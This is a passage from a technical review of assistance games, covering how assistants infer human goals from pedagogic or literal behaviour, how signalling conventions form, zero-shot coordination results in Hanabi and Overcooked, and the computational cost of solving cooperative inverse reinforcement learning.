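The procedure fails even in the kitchen game, which has only three dishes and three ingredients, and where the human loses nothing by signalling. A literal assistant that sees eggs considers pancakes and an omelette equally likely, so it is as likely to add flour as cheese. The other ingredients leave it just as undecided. A pedagogic cook who wants pancakes therefore gains nothing by choosing eggs over flour, and the procedure classifies the game as not separable. Two perfect conventions exist, but four steps of reasoning from symmetrical assumptions cannot select either one. The block game avoids this problem because only one convention can succeed for both shapes.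 The wide shape requires a side block from the human, which leaves the top block to signal the tall shape.

An action that is best for several goals can still rule out others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to future work. They also leave open a version of the procedure that would narrow down the goal over several turns, which most realistic tasks would need. The theorem also inherits the assumption that both players know the assistant's prior, and it holds exactly only for a perfectly reliable human.

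### The earlier fixed-point account

An earlier approach does not stop after four steps. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a human policy and an assistant's interpretation that already fit each other. In their model, the human sees the assistant's action r before choosing a. The two conditions are

P(a, given θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(b, a, r; θ)),

b′(θ) ∝ P(a, given θ) × b(θ).

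Q is the total reward the human can expect, including reward that depends on what the assistant later does with its new belief, b′. The human's choice therefore depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how the human chooses. A solution is a fixed point, where the choice and the interpretation are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find one for the last turn and then work backwards through the game.

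A simulated kitchen illustrates the method. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Only the assistant can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic assistant infers that the dish is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A literal assistant, which in this study expects the human to act as if the assistant already knew the recipe, fails to infer the dish from the same actions.

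In a larger version with four recipes, Fisac and colleagues computed how often each pair would cook the right one:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and assistant | Pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 5, the pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the literal pair. But the assistant has the right model of the human in every case, so the table doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues also noted that there may be more than one fixed point, each with its own convention, and left open how the players would settle on one.

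### Which mistake costs more?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what an assistant should assume when it does not know whether the person is teaching. The assistant can err by reading a pedagogic human literally or by reading a literal human as a teacher.

In one example, an assistant knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. Both routes are equally good. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. A literal assistant, which assumes the human is literal, then gives a probability of two thirds that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the human is pedagogic, is certain that it is forbidden.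 That conclusion is far too strong if the person was simply walking somewhere.

Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is never the cheaper one. In any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pragmatic assistant and pedagogic human
2. literal assistant and pedagogic human
3. literal assistant and literal human
4. pragmatic assistant and literal human

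The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so a literal assistant cannot do better with that human. The literal assistant is likewise the best response to the literal human. To connect these two comparisons, the proof requires only that a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human does, so the pedagogic human does not have to teach perfectly.

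The block game fits this ranking. With b = 0.2 and reliable players, the average rewards are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic assistant | 1.2 | 2 |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with a literal human because a literal human who wants the tall shape may start with a side block, which the assistant takes as a request for the wide one. At this prior, the pragmatic assistant does better overall only if more than half of its users are pedagogic. If b were 0.01, about 98% of them would have to be pedagogic.

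Milli and Dragan then tested both assistants on human behaviour. They reused the demonstrations from the tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which some people were teaching a partner and others were only doing the task. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, so the assistant had to infer which of eight possible reward functions was right. They took their models of the human from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018). The pedagogic model adds a bonus to the grid's reward whenever an action increases a literal observer's belief in the true reward function.

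As the theory predicted, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. The theory also predicted that the pragmatic assistant would do better than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, but it did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic assistant did come first when simulated humans followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the model must not fully describe how people teach.

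Some of the people asked to teach may have behaved literally. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this 70% share, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. They also modeled each person as mixing the two policies from step to step. The pragmatic assistant was 97% accurate when everyone had the same equal mixture, but again 90% accurate when the mixture was estimated separately for each person. Literal behavior explains only part of the result, since a pragmatic assistant with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The rest must come from other differences between people and the model.

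The mixed model predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the pragmatic assistant did not improve the assistant's inferences. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals but worse at inferring goals from actions. However, their proof uses an example in which one goal is twice as common in the data as the other, while the assistant assumes that both are equally likely. The less predictive model's error happens to offset this wrong prior. With the correct prior, the more predictive model would do just as well in this example.

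### How far does the 2026 reply answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and so gives the human more control over the outcome. The block game supports the point about control, because a human can get either shape with a pragmatic assistant under any prior, but cannot get the wide shape with a literal assistant when b is below one third. The word "responsive" fits the game less well, because the pragmatic assistant always adds a side block, while the literal one adjusts its reply to the human's block and produces the tall shape every time.

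Milli and Dragan ranked average reward, which is different from control over the outcome. Their ranking still holds in the block game, where a literal human earns less with the pragmatic assistant. The reply therefore identifies two situations in which the objection matters less, but does not refute it.

In the first case, people use the assistant more than once. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the wide one can start with a top block next time, but someone whose wide shapes always come out tall cannot fix this by acting differently. Milli and Dragan suggested that simpler robots might be better if people found them easier to teach, and few rules are easier to learn than always adding a side block.

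In the second, the assistant's prior is wrong. The ranking assumes that each assistant is the best response to its human, which requires an accurate prior. Suppose the assistant believes that only 20% of people want the wide shape, but half actually do. Even if every human is literal, the pragmatic assistant earns 1.5 on average and the literal one earns 1. In the block game, the pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one with literal humans whenever more than a third of them want the wide shape.

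The reply does not address the experimental part of the objection. Milli and Dragan found that a pragmatic assistant did no better than a literal one with real people who were trying to teach, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested no people. A pragmatic reading is reasonable when users can learn how the assistant behaves or when the assistant's prior is doubtful. The literal reading remains safer when the assistant has a reliable prior and is dealing with a stranger only once.

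### What people do, and what assistants can learn from it

The choice also depends on how often people teach without being asked. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs of people play a game in which one player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to a certain room. The other player could move a block or pass. Nobody asked the player with the goal to teach, but when that player's first move brought the goal closer, it tended to rule out more of the 48 possible goals than a random move of equal immediate value. This is evidence that people teach when they can do so without giving up immediate progress.

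In the same game, a single move could fit many goals. In one position, moving a certain blue block to the target room was consistent with six goals, and uncovering another blue block was consistent with twelve. Helpers often waited for more evidence, passing on more than 40% of their first turns, an option the assistant in the block example doesn't have.

People also seem to lose little by assuming that someone is teaching them. In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed new participants the recorded paths from the tile experiment and told some of them that the person in the recording was trying to show them which colours were safe. This raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14, and they found no sign that the benefit depended on whether the person had really been teaching. A demonstration made to teach helped more, raising the odds by a factor of 1.5. Expecting to be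 taught may have just made people pay closer attention, but it did not cause the harm that Milli and Dragan found with their pragmatic assistant.

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained simulated robot arms to stack blocks from 100 demonstrations per goal. When the teacher made no effort to be clear, a "pragmatic" learner inferred the goal correctly 61% of the time and a literal one 31%. But the learner was pragmatic only in that it practised recognizing its own goals from its own movements. It had no model of the teacher's intentions, so the result does not settle whether pragmatic assistants do better when nobody is teaching.

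The literal reading can also be wrong, because it relies on its own model of how people choose. The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) include a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An assistant using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. In these simulations, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did far more damage than the irrational behaviour did when the assistant had the right model.

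It is hard to say how accurate an assistant's model of the human needs to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small but maliciously chosen error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Designers therefore have reason to improve their models of people, although this limit does not guarantee that every improvement in prediction will make the inferred reward more accurate.

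An assistant can also learn how to interpret people without assuming that they are literal or pedagogic. Behaviour alone is not enough, because the same actions usually fit many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples whose rewards they already knew. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when these were very poor. The method requires people to behave the same way in use as in training, but in an assistance game they may act differently once they learn how the assistant responds.

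## Which equilibria exist, and how do the players settle on one?

Suppose the human wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and can press one of two unmarked buttons. The assistant sees which button the human pressed and brings one of the drinks. Both players get 1 if the drink is the right one and 0 otherwise, regardless of which button the human pressed. Even this small assistance game has both good and bad equilibria.

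Each player has four policies, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the expected reward for each:

| Human's policy | Left means tea, right means coffee | Left means coffee, right means tea | Always bring tea | Always bring coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left for tea, right for coffee | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Left for coffee, right for tea | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always left | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always right | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

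The two pairs that always succeed are the optimal conventions. If each player follows a different convention, the human gets the wrong drink every time. This mismatch is not an equilibrium, because either player could fix it by switching. But if both switch at once, they are mismatched again.

Now suppose the human always presses left and the assistant always brings tea. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. The assistant brings tea whatever the human presses, so no press can affect the outcome. The human presses left whatever the goal, so the assistant's belief stays at one half and no reply is better than another. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) notes in his lecture *Cheap Talk* that every game in which messages don't directly affect payoffs has one, even when the players' interests coincide. The equilibrium is weak because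 neither player loses anything by changing alone, whereas a player who abandons an optimal convention alone earns less. If the human happens to start pressing left for tea and right for coffee, the assistant can do better by responding to the presses.

With n equally likely goals, n buttons and n drinks, there are n! optimal conventions, because the human can assign the buttons to the goals in any order. Three goals allow 6 conventions and ten goals allow 3,628,800. If each player picks a convention at random, the assistant is equally likely to read a given press as a request for any of the n drinks, so the expected reward is 1/n, the same as if the assistant ignored the button and guessed.

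With three or more goals, the players can also get stuck in an equilibrium where the human's actions distinguish some goals but not others. In the kitchen example, the human puts out flour whether the goal is pancakes or biscuits, and the biscuits always fail.

### Signals with costs and uses

David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the basic version, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both earn 1 if the act fits the state. In the button game, the human is the sender, the assistant is the receiver and the goal is the state. Lewis called a pair of policies a signalling system if the act always fits the state. Rearranging the signals in both policies produces another signalling system,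 so a signal's meaning depends only on which equilibrium the players have reached.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), Lewis required a convention to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A person and a machine can hardly satisfy this condition when they first interact.

Lewis's signals affect payoffs only through the receiver's response, whereas most actions in an assistance game also raise or lower payoffs directly. Suppose the left button is stiff and pressing it lowers the payoff by 0.2. If the human wants coffee on three mornings out of four and tea on the fourth, using the stiff button for tea earns 0.95 on average and using it for coffee earns 0.85. Both conventions are still equilibria, but only the first is optimal. Such direct effects can also make the uninformative equilibrium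 harder to leave. In an example from Skyrms, sending one of the signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 and attending to signals lowers the receiver's by 0.1, so a player who departs alone from the uninformative equilibrium is strictly worse off.

The uninformative equilibrium can disappear when the payoff from the human's action depends on the goal. In a version with a teapot and a coffee pot instead of buttons, the human takes one pot from the cupboard and the assistant fetches tea leaves or ground coffee. Using the wrong pot lowers the payoff by 0.3. If the assistant ignores the pots, the human has no reason to take the wrong one, so the choice of pot reveals the drink and the assistant gains by paying attention to it.

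The reversed convention is still an equilibrium. Suppose the human takes the coffee pot to ask for tea, and the assistant interprets it that way, so they earn 0.7. A human who switched to the teapot would avoid the 0.3 loss but get the wrong drink, and an assistant that switched would bring the wrong drink every time. Skyrms found the same in his own example, where the sender can keep using the "wrong" signals even though this lowers the sender's reward. A shared reward and useful actions therefore don't guarantee the best equilibrium.

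### Ways to choose a convention

What an action is useful for is often the best guide to its meaning. An assistant that interprets the choice of a teapot literally, as if the human were making tea alone, reaches the better convention immediately. The block-building game works similarly, but the kitchen game does not, because each ingredient is equally useful for two dishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers argue that conventions are arbitrary only to a degree, which depends on how likely people are to arrive at them and keep them. On this view, choosing the teapot to signal tea is less arbitrary than pressing left to signal it.

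When the task offers no guide, people look for an option that stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central station. This is a focal point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Fisac and colleagues give an example in which the human presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems obvious, but the opposite code is also an equilibrium, and a machine that has learned nothing about people has no reason to prefer either. Fisac and colleagues expect that a competent assistant will have to take account of the conventions people find obvious.

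The players can also agree in advance on what each action means. A manufacturer can print "tea" on a button, or the human can explain what each press will mean. This works for two buttons, but listing everything a cook might convey by waiting instead of adding spinach is harder. Even without an agreement, players who repeat the game usually arrive at a signalling system by learning from their successes, according to *Homonyms and context in signalling game with reinforcement learning*, but an assistant with a new user has no earlier rounds to learn from.

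### Training without arbitrary conventions

Engineers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which a learning program controls both players and improves their policies together. In the button game, self-play finds a perfect convention, but chance determines which one, so two agents from separate training runs will either always succeed together or always fail. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents that work well with unfamiliar partners from the first meeting.

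*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they earn its reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Partners who train together through self-play always settle on one of the nine, because those give the highest reward. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both pulled the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward.

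Their training method, Other-Play, finds that lever. It starts from the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. It then looks for the pair of policies with the highest value of

average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ(π₂) is the second policy after relabelling. During training, each player sees a randomly relabelled version of the same game in every episode. A private code that depends on the labels then fails as often in training as it would with a stranger, so the agents do not learn it.

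In the button game, swapping the buttons changes no reward. A player with a perfect convention is therefore equally likely to meet a partner with the same convention or the opposite one, and the average reward is ½, no better than guessing. In the game with the pots, the only symmetry swaps the pots and the drinks together, because swapping the pots alone changes which pot suits which drink. This symmetry leaves both conventions unchanged. The natural convention is still worth 1 and the reversed one 0.7, so Other-Play selects the natural one.

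Hu and colleagues prove that if all designers use Other-Play, none of them can gain by adopting another learning rule, and no other rule they could all adopt would do better. The proof assumes that no labels distinguish symmetrical options, but people do use such labels. In the example with the coloured buttons, swapping the two buttons changes no reward, so Other-Play would treat the matching and the opposite codes as equally good. It would ignore the colours, which a person would use to choose between the codes.

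*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) identifies the same gap. Ruling out arbitrary conventions does not determine which of several symmetrical targets the agents should choose. The paper proposes using shared attention to break the symmetry. If both players are looking at the same one of two identical cups, for example, the cups are no longer interchangeable.

Another method, off-belief learning, trains a new policy on the assumption that a fixed reference policy produced all past actions and that the new policy will produce all future ones. Suppose the reference policy acts at random. In the game with the pots, the assistant at first ignores which pot the human picked, because it assumes the choice was random, and the human learns to take the useful one. If this new policy becomes the reference for a second round, the assistant learns to bring the matching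 drink. In the button game, further rounds do not help. The human never has a reason to prefer one button, so the presses remain meaningless as long as the human breaks ties at random.

### What happened in Hanabi and Overcooked

Researchers have tested these methods mainly in two games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank to help each other play cards in the right order. A perfect score is 25. Experienced players attach extra meanings to hints, so the game depends heavily on conventions.

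Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play averaged 23.97 when paired with themselves but only 2.52 with separately trained agents of the same kind. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. Adding Other-Play, with the five card colours as the symmetries, raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were playable.

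Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with copies trained from different random seeds, so a high score with such copies did not ensure a high score with people.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using simulated human players. They trained these stand-ins on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi community, then paired them with various agents:

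| Partner of the simulated human | Average score |
|---|---|
| Another simulated human | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with an imitation of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the community's conventions explained | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 |

In this benchmark, a third mistake reduces the score to zero, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep their points, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Most Other-Play games went well, with a median score of 19, but the average is low because some games ended in a third mistake and scored zero. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

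Off-belief learning came close to the level of the simulated humans without using any human games. Training with human data can give even better results if there is enough of it. An agent trained with an imitation of the whole collection of human games scored 22.59, but the test favoured it because the simulated humans had learned from the same games. The games also came from players who share a published set of conventions, which a newcomer to Hanabi would not know. Dizdarević and colleagues have yet to test their simulated humans against live players.

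The other game, Overcooked, is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many dishes as possible in a fixed time. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The agents that did better with people did so by adapting to their partner's actions.

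Later work trained agents with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared several such methods in a user study in one small kitchen. An expert human partner averaged 3.25 with people, and only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions did better. Only 2,349 of the 5,000 situations that agent met with people clearly belonged to a convention from its training, so some of its success may have come from broad experience rather than from learning the convention people use.

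Training with partners who follow different conventions does not prepare an agent for partners who have different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. An agent whose training partners had all learned to make onion soup, each in its own way, ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. In most Overcooked experiments, both players know what earns points, but an assistant in an assistance game has to infer the goal and the convention at the same time.

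### What depends on the shared reward

All the failures so far are failures of coordination, since the human never gains by misleading an assistant that earns the same reward. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when interests diverge, a sender who knows a number reveals only which of several intervals it lies in.

Wolitzky gives an example of why the sender cannot be more precise. The sender sees a number that is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The receiver wants to choose that number, but the sender wants a choice 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report ¼, because a choice of ¼ is 1/16 from what the sender wants and a choice of 0 is 3/16 from it. So the receiver cannot trust precise reports. If the number is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the sender wants a choice 0.1 higher, the sender can credibly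 convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the sender wants a choice 0.25 or more higher, the sender can convey nothing.

This difference is zero in an assistance game with one human, but not when the assistant serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that watches each person act and then maximizes the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

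Suppose two colleagues share an office, and one likes it at 19 degrees and the other at 23. Each spends a day there alone and sets the thermostat, and the assistant then keeps the office at the average of the two settings. If both are honest, it chooses 21. The colleague who prefers 23 can get it by choosing 27 while the other is honest. If both exaggerate and the dial runs from 15 to 30, they end up at opposite ends and the assistant chooses 22.5.

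A common form of inverse reinforcement learning is open to the same manipulation. It looks for a reward that would lead the assistant to match the average of the demonstrations on features such as how often they visit each kind of place. With N people, a person's best misleading demonstration has feature values as close as possible to N times their own ideal values minus the sum of the others' demonstrated values. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, a second paper that year by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), showed that a computer can find this demonstration in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

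People do not always have a reason to mislead. In a simulated grid world with three features, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues computed the best demonstration for a person who valued the first two. An honest demonstration was best when the other person valued only the first feature, but a misleading one was better when the other person valued only the third.

Combining the demonstrations differently cannot remove the problem altogether. A 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that if the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them, any deterministic rule that never rewards strategic behaviour must either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues compare this kind of exaggeration with what happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and within a day pranksters had taught it to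 make racist comments by sending it extreme messages.

Misleading the assistant is less attractive when doing so has a downside. The colleague who sets the thermostat to 27 has to spend a day in an overheated room. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 23 degrees, and that day matters as much as all the later ones together, the best setting for them against an honest colleague is only 23.8.

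Fickinger, Critch and colleagues proved that people have no reason to mislead the assistant if the reward from the demonstration itself has enough weight. They also calculated what happens with a smaller weight when three people vote on three options and ties are broken at random. A voter whose favourite is in a three-way tie gains by switching to their second choice if it is worth more than the average of the three options. Switching therefore helps for one third of all possible preferences. That share falls to one ninth if voters also receive the reward of the option they vote for, weighted equally with the reward from the result.

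## How is the best pair of policies computed?

Even if the human and the assistant could agree on their policies in advance, they would still have to find the best pair. In the kitchen game they could check all 729 pairs, but in longer games there are soon too many to check. Researchers have found methods that need much less computation, which rely on the fact that the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other does not.

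### Players who see different things

An assistance game is a special case of a decentralized POMDP, in which two or more players share a reward but each has to act on private observations. Two robots pushing a box together face such a problem if communicating takes time they could spend pushing. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) established how hard these problems are.

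For a task of limited length, a computer can solve an MDP in polynomial time. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and exact methods can take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a decentralized POMDP with only two players is complete for a larger class, NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), so no polynomial-time method can exist for it. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

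The number of possible policies grows rapidly with the number of moves. If a player receives one of two signals before each of five moves, the player must plan for 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 histories. With two actions available after each history, the player has 2⁶² policies, or about 4.6 billion billion. A sixth move raises the number to 2¹²⁶.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to cover a square grid with patterned tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if the two tiles break the rules of the puzzle. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding the loss only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. Picking two squares from a 256 by 256 grid takes only 32 steps, so a short game can contain a puzzle with 65,536 squares.

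Assistance games avoid the worst of this, because the goal is the only secret.

### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a way to turn a problem with several players into a problem with one. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a rule, called a prescription, for turning private information into an action.

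In their smallest example, two players both see a shared signal, and each also sees a private one. Each player then chooses between two actions. Every signal has two possible values, so a policy covers four combinations of signals. That gives each player 16 policies, or 256 pairs in all. The coordinator sees the shared signal first, then chooses a rule for how each player responds to the private one. Each player has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared signal and 32 to check in total.

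In a longer game, the coordinator holds a belief about everything that is not common knowledge, issues prescriptions, sees whatever new information the players then share, and updates the belief. The coordinator is a single decision maker with an incomplete view, so this is an ordinary POMDP. Nobody has to play the coordinator in practice, because each player sees everything the coordinator would see and can work out the same prescriptions alone.

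Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this method to assistance games. In a general decentralized POMDP, the coordinator may have to consider every private observation each player may have made so far, and the list grows with every step. In an assistance game, the only private information is the goal, θ. The number of possibilities is therefore the number of world states times the number of goals, so a game with 100 states and 10 goals has 1,000. The coordinator also sees the world state, so it is uncertain only about the goal, and its belief is the same as the assistant's. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and that belief.

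The method is still expensive, because the coordinator does not know the goal and has to tell the human what to do for each one. In the kitchen, one prescription is "flour for pancakes, eggs for an omelette, cheese for biscuits", and there are 3³ = 27 of them. In general, the coordinator chooses at each step from

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ|

combinations, where the bars stand for the number of actions or goals. With 4 human actions and 10 goals, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, rules for the human alone, and each additional goal multiplies the number by four.

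### A separate choice for each goal

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor. A Bellman update is the standard step for solving a planning problem backwards from the end. It computes what a choice is worth now from the immediate reward and the value, already known, of what can follow. Their version works as follows:

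1. List the assistant's possible plans for the last turn and compute what each is worth in every state and for every goal.
2. Go back one turn. A plan σ now consists of an immediate action r and, for each human action a, a later plan v(a) with which the assistant would continue.
3. For each state and goal, compute what every human action would earn if the assistant followed this plan, and assume that the human takes the best one.
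4. Discard plans that are not the best under any belief, and repeat from step 2 until the start of the game.
5. Choose the plan with the highest average value under the assistant's initial belief.

In symbols, the third step is

V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′, given s, a, r) × V(v(a); s′, θ).

The method saves computation by taking the maximum separately for each goal. A plan fixes the assistant's reply to eggs, whatever the cook would have done with another dish in mind, so the best action for one goal does not depend on the human's choices for the others. With 4 actions and 10 goals, the computer compares 40 values for each state and plan instead of considering 1,048,576 rules. The assistant's interpretation of an action still depends on the human's whole policy, but the method accounts for this in the last step, when it compares complete plans.

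In the kitchen, the assistant has 27 plans. These are three of them, with the cook's best choice in brackets:

| Assistant's plan | Pancakes | Omelette | Biscuits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add eggs to flour, cheese to eggs, flour to cheese | 1 (flour) | 1 (eggs) | 1 (cheese) | 1 |
| Add cheese to flour, flour to eggs, eggs to cheese | 1 (eggs) | 1 (cheese) | 1 (flour) | 1 |
| Always add eggs | 1 (flour) | 1 (cheese) | 0 (any) | ⅔ |

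The method finds both perfect conventions but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Nobody can program a person to follow either, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that computing an optimal pair might help train people to be better teachers.

The update also works for people who make mistakes, whereas the coordinator's solution assumes that the human follows the prescription perfectly. Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum in the formula with an average weighted by how likely the human is to take each action, as long as those probabilities depend on what the actions are worth. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, for example, a cook who faces the first plan in the table picks the right ingredient 58% of the time, so the plan is worth 0.58 instead of 1. At β = 3, it is worth 0.91.

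### What the new update made solvable

Malik and colleagues compared the old and new updates on a cooking game in which each player could prepare one ingredient, or nothing, at every step. With two ingredients, the human had three actions, and exact solutions took the following times on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Recipes | Rules for the human at each step | Old update | New update |
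|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times faster than the old one. Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods more than adding recipes did. The old update did not finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

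Larger games required approximation. One common method, point-based value iteration, computes good plans only for a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour of computing, the standard version found a plan with zero value, while the version with the new update reached the maximum value. The updated version also reached the maximum with seven ingredients. Another method estimates the value of plans from simulated games. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the new update raised this method's average reward from 0.43 to 0.63. The largest cooking game had around 10¹⁰ states. These were big advances in 2018, but the games had only a handful of possible goals.

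In some solutions, the human's actions taught the assistant the goal, although nobody had programmed this behavior. On the first turn of a game with two recipes, a human who wanted soup prepared tomatoes, while one who wanted a sandwich did nothing. Doing nothing wasted a turn, but it signaled the sandwich, whereas any sandwich ingredient could also have been for the soup.

The assistant's success depended far more on whether the simulated human taught in this way than on whether the assistant allowed for mistakes. In a game with three ingredients and four recipes, an assistant that planned for a perfectly rational teacher made the right dish 96.1% of the time when the teacher made Boltzmann errors. Planning for those errors raised this only to 96.9%. When the human made the same kind of errors but acted as if alone, the two assistants succeeded 36% and 41% of the time.

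Even with the new update, the number of plans grows very quickly, because each plan needs a continuation for every human action. If both players have four actions, the assistant has 4 plans with one turn left, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 with two turns left, and more than four trillion with three. Discarding inferior plans helps, but it may not remove enough of them.

Even a single round can be hard to solve. Suppose the human has ten signals that do not directly affect the reward, there are a thousand equally likely goals, and each possible reply satisfies some of them. The best plan uses the ten replies that together satisfy the most goals. Finding them is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a related limit for pairs who play repeatedly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs still too slow for an assistant that must respond while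 a person works, so they looked for games that their one-round method can solve.

### When the human's policy is fixed

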